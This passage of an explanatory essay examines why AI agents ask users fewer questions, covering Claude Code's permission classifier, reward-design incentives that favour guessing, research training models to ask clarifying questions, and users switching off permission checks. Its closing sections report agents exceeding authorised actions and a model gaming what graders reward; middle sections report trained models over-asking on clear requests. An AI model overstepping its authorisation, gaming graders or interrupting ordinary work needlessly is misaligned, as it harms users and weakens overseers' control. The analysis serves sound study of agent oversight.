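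Auto mode doesn't fit neatly into any of the three reasons, because a classifier now answers most of the permission requests that a person used to answer. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program returns to manual approval. A fall in the number of prompts after August 2026 is therefore not evidence that Claude has become more competent or more inclined to guess.

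Anthropic also stopped charging users on these plans for the extra computing the classifier needs, which made it cheaper to do without a human reviewer.

### Who pays for a question

A robotaxi company pays its responders, so it can save money when its cars ask for help less often. Keeping about 70 responders on duty, as Waymo did in February, takes roughly 613,000 hours of work a year. Assuming an hour costs $25 including overheads, the total is about $15 million a year, or about 74 cents a ride at 400,000 rides a week. Halving the staff would save about 37 cents a ride.

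For a fleet of 20,000 cars with the same ratio of responders to cars, the yearly bill would be about $100 million, so the incentive to reduce requests grows with the fleet. But a company needs enough staff for its busiest hours and for surges, so a lower average request rate lets it cut staff only if those peaks shrink too.

A robotaxi company also loses money from many of the mistakes its cars make when they don't ask for help. When a car gets stuck, the company loses fares and has to send someone to retrieve it, and it may face fines or a suspended permit. Some of the harm falls on other drivers and the emergency services, but the company loses enough to have a reason to let its cars keep asking useful questions.

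With a coding agent, the user usually has to answer the questions, and the user's project suffers if the agent guesses wrong. The developer chooses the default, though neither problem affects it much. Customers notice an interruption immediately but may not discover a wrong guess for weeks, so competition for customers could favour agents that ask too little. A developer that charges by usage also earns more while an agent works than while it waits, although there is no evidence that this influenced OpenAI's guides or Anthropic's default.

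### Why rewarding finished tasks discourages questions

Commercial pressure acts on a model that already has habits from its training. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose the task is to repair a program, but the instructions leave out a detail. The grader gives 1 if the repaired program passes its tests and 0 otherwise, and nobody plays the user to answer questions.

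1. The agent notices that the detail is missing. It can guess, with a 25 per cent chance of passing, or it can ask.
2. If it asks, nobody replies. The attempt ends there, with the program still broken.
3. The grader runs the tests. The unfinished program scores 0, while guesses score 0.25 on average.
4. The training makes guessing more likely and asking less likely.

The size of this effect depends on the training method. The three projects described below, which teach models to ask, all use a method that compares several attempts at the same task:

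> advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes an attempt with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model guesses in four attempts, one of which passes, and asks a question in a fifth. The mean score is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the successful guess has an advantage of 2 and each of the other attempts, including the question, has −0.5. The guesses average 0.125, so training makes guessing more likely overall, even though three of the four guesses failed, and makes asking less likely, even though it was the most sensible response.

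During training, a developer might let the agent continue after it asks a question that nobody answers. Asking then doesn't help the agent, and if its steps are limited, asking leaves fewer for the task. Either way, the agent learns that questions are worthless, which is no longer true once it has a real user.

Adding a simulated user to answer the agent's questions fixes this. If the user's answer raises the chance of passing to 80 per cent, asking scores 0.8 on average, while guessing still scores 0.25. The agent then learns to ask, unless the grader deducts more than 0.55 for each question.

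It's unclear how well this describes the training of commercial models, because their developers don't publish their reward rules in enough detail. OpenAI says it designed Astra to ask useful questions, which suggests that at least some commercial training rewards them.

### Right-or-wrong grading

Tests of finished models can create the same incentive. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer, a question and an admission of ignorance all score 0, then any guess with a chance of being right is better than asking. A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer loses k points, guessing has a positive average score only when the chance of being right, p, is high enough:

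> guess when p > k / (1 + k)

If a test doesn't penalise wrong answers, the model should always guess. If a wrong answer loses one point, it should guess only when it is more than 50 per cent sure, and if a wrong answer loses three points, only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. Zhao and colleagues point out that most question-answering tests give the model a complete question and judge only the final answer, so they can't show whether it would have asked for a missing detail.

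In their own results on 400 incomplete questions in mathematics, medicine, science and reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, gave the right final answer 57 per cent of the time. But it had obtained all the missing details from the simulated user in only 12 per cent of the cases where it answered. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since some questions were multiple-choice, and in other cases the model may have inferred the missing detail. A test that counted only right answers would score these the same as answers based on full information.

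A developer who uses such a score to choose between two versions of a model will tend to pick the one that guesses better. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants the model to ask less. It is unknown how much this has affected today's agents.

### Attempts to reward good questions

Several research groups have changed the reward so that asking the user a question can increase it. Three of them trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a small open model, and used language models to simulate the users.

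*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model on about 25,000 artificial conversations about tasks such as booking hotels and trains. The model is rewarded for correctly marking its private reasoning and its question to the user, and for asking a question that a second language model judges to be relevant, clear and specific. It gets no reward for completing the booking.

Even so, the share of tasks it completed rose from 25.6 to 46.2 per cent, slightly above the 44.1 per cent of the much larger Claude Sonnet 4. The average conversation fell from 8.1 turns to 5.8, because one well-chosen early question prevented several confused exchanges later. A simpler method, which trained the model on pairs of conversations with and without the necessary question, did almost as well at 45.7 per cent. The comparison therefore supports teaching models to ask, but gives little evidence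 about which method is better.

The researchers acknowledge that they didn't penalize needless questions. An output also earned full marks for format only if it contained a question, so the training encouraged too many questions, roughly the opposite of the problem with rewarding finished tasks. The test conversations came from the same source as the training data, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training conversations, judged the questions and played the user. A model trained to score well with Claude may do less well with people.

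Zhao and colleagues tied the reward to a list of the missing details in each question. Before the last turn, the model gets these scores:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers too early | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the list | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the missing details | 0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | 1.0 |

On the last turn, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and another question −2. After this training, the model's accuracy on the incomplete questions rose from 33 to 62 per cent. It obtained all the missing details before answering in 68 per cent of cases, up from 21. In only 3 per cent of conversations did it ask another question once it had everything it needed.

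The researchers also trained a version to spot false statements in questions, such as a mistaken step in a calculation. That version corrected all the false statements in 89 per cent of its answers, up from 19 per cent before training, but it asked needless questions in 46 per cent of conversations. It was also less accurate on questions with false statements than the version trained on missing details (55 against 63 per cent).

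Both versions became too cautious with clear requests. On a separate test, the original model answered every clear request directly, while the version trained on missing details did so 62.5 per cent of the time and the other version 50 per cent. This is probably because every training question had something missing or wrong, so the models were never trained to answer a complete one. The size of the effect is uncertain because the test appears to have had only about eight clear requests, judging by the published percentages.

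Li and colleagues included clear questions in the training. Their method rewards a question by how much the user's reply helps a fixed copy of the model predict the right answer:

> information gain = log(chance of the right answer with the reply) − log(chance without it)

If a reply raises the chance from 20 to 60 per cent, the gain is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. The researchers multiply this by 0.3, which gives the question a reward of 0.33. A vague question that produces a useless reply gets no reward. They use a fixed copy of the model so that the reward doesn't drift as the model changes during training.

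A further reward depends on whether people labelled the original question ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question, and loses 0.3 for not asking about one or for asking about a clear one. It gains nothing extra for answering a clear question directly. When the researchers removed this part of the reward, the model asked about far fewer of the ambiguous questions.

Before the reinforcement learning, the model was trained to imitate example conversations that contained clarification questions, but it never asked one when tested at that stage. Its answers scored 0.58 out of 1 for overlap with the correct ones, and the full method raised this to 0.80.

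The trained model asked for clarification on 87 per cent of ambiguous questions and 26 per cent of clear ones, but only 16 per cent of the questions in the main dataset were ambiguous. Out of 1,000 questions, it would ask about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about 61 per cent of its requests would be needless. If real users mostly write clear instructions, even a fairly selective agent could interrupt them mostly with questions it didn't need to ask.

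The method also depends on labels that mark which questions are ambiguous. Researchers can label questions about financial tables, but labeling every point where an agent should stop in a day-long software task would be much harder.

### The case for asking less

Anthropic's approval experiment suggests that people who get too many questions start to ignore them. They can also switch them off. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules are broad enough to let nearly any command through. 62 per cent of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or told the program not to ask again about such commands.

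Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because frequent prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether. If the prompts had stayed as frequent, those engineers might have worked with no checks. The classifier has since blocked something in about 10 per cent of Gusto's sessions.

Suppose an agent asks 100 questions, ten of them about real dangers, and its user reads only a fifth of the questions. The user will consider about two of the ten dangers. If the agent asked only 20 questions, eight of them about dangers, and the user read 60 per cent, the user would consider about five. Asking fewer questions would protect the user better, even though the agent would never mention two of the dangers. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on people paying more attention when they get fewer questions, which Anthropic's experiment didn't test.

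OpenAI's advice against stopping is therefore more reasonable than it looks in isolation. A developer whose agent asks permission to read a file can sensibly tell it not to. But a blanket instruction may also stop the agent from asking questions that only the user can answer. OpenAI's later guides reduce that risk by naming the actions that still need confirmation, though an agent can follow such a list and still spend a night building something the user didn't want.

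### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In 2026 OpenAI also reported cases in which its agents went beyond what people had asked or authorised them to do. When it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it had strengthened protections against unauthorised actions, partly by training the model to respect safety and security boundaries. That shows OpenAI took the problem seriously, but it doesn't identify the cause. Pressure to ask less could have contributed, because an agent that has learned never to stop might also learn to ignore limits.

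In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, comes closer to a causal claim, arguing that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would reward and therefore often drifts beyond the task. This claim is based on Mowshowitz's impression of the model's behaviour rather than a study of its training.

Better evidence would come from repeating the incidents with one thing changed. If an agent stayed within its instructions once the developer removed wording such as "never stop", the prompt would be a likely cause. If a model trained without a user to answer its questions overstepped, and an otherwise identical copy trained with one did not, that would suggest that the reward was the cause. An agent may also exceed its instructions because it has misread them or believes it already has permission, so it would see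 no reason to ask.
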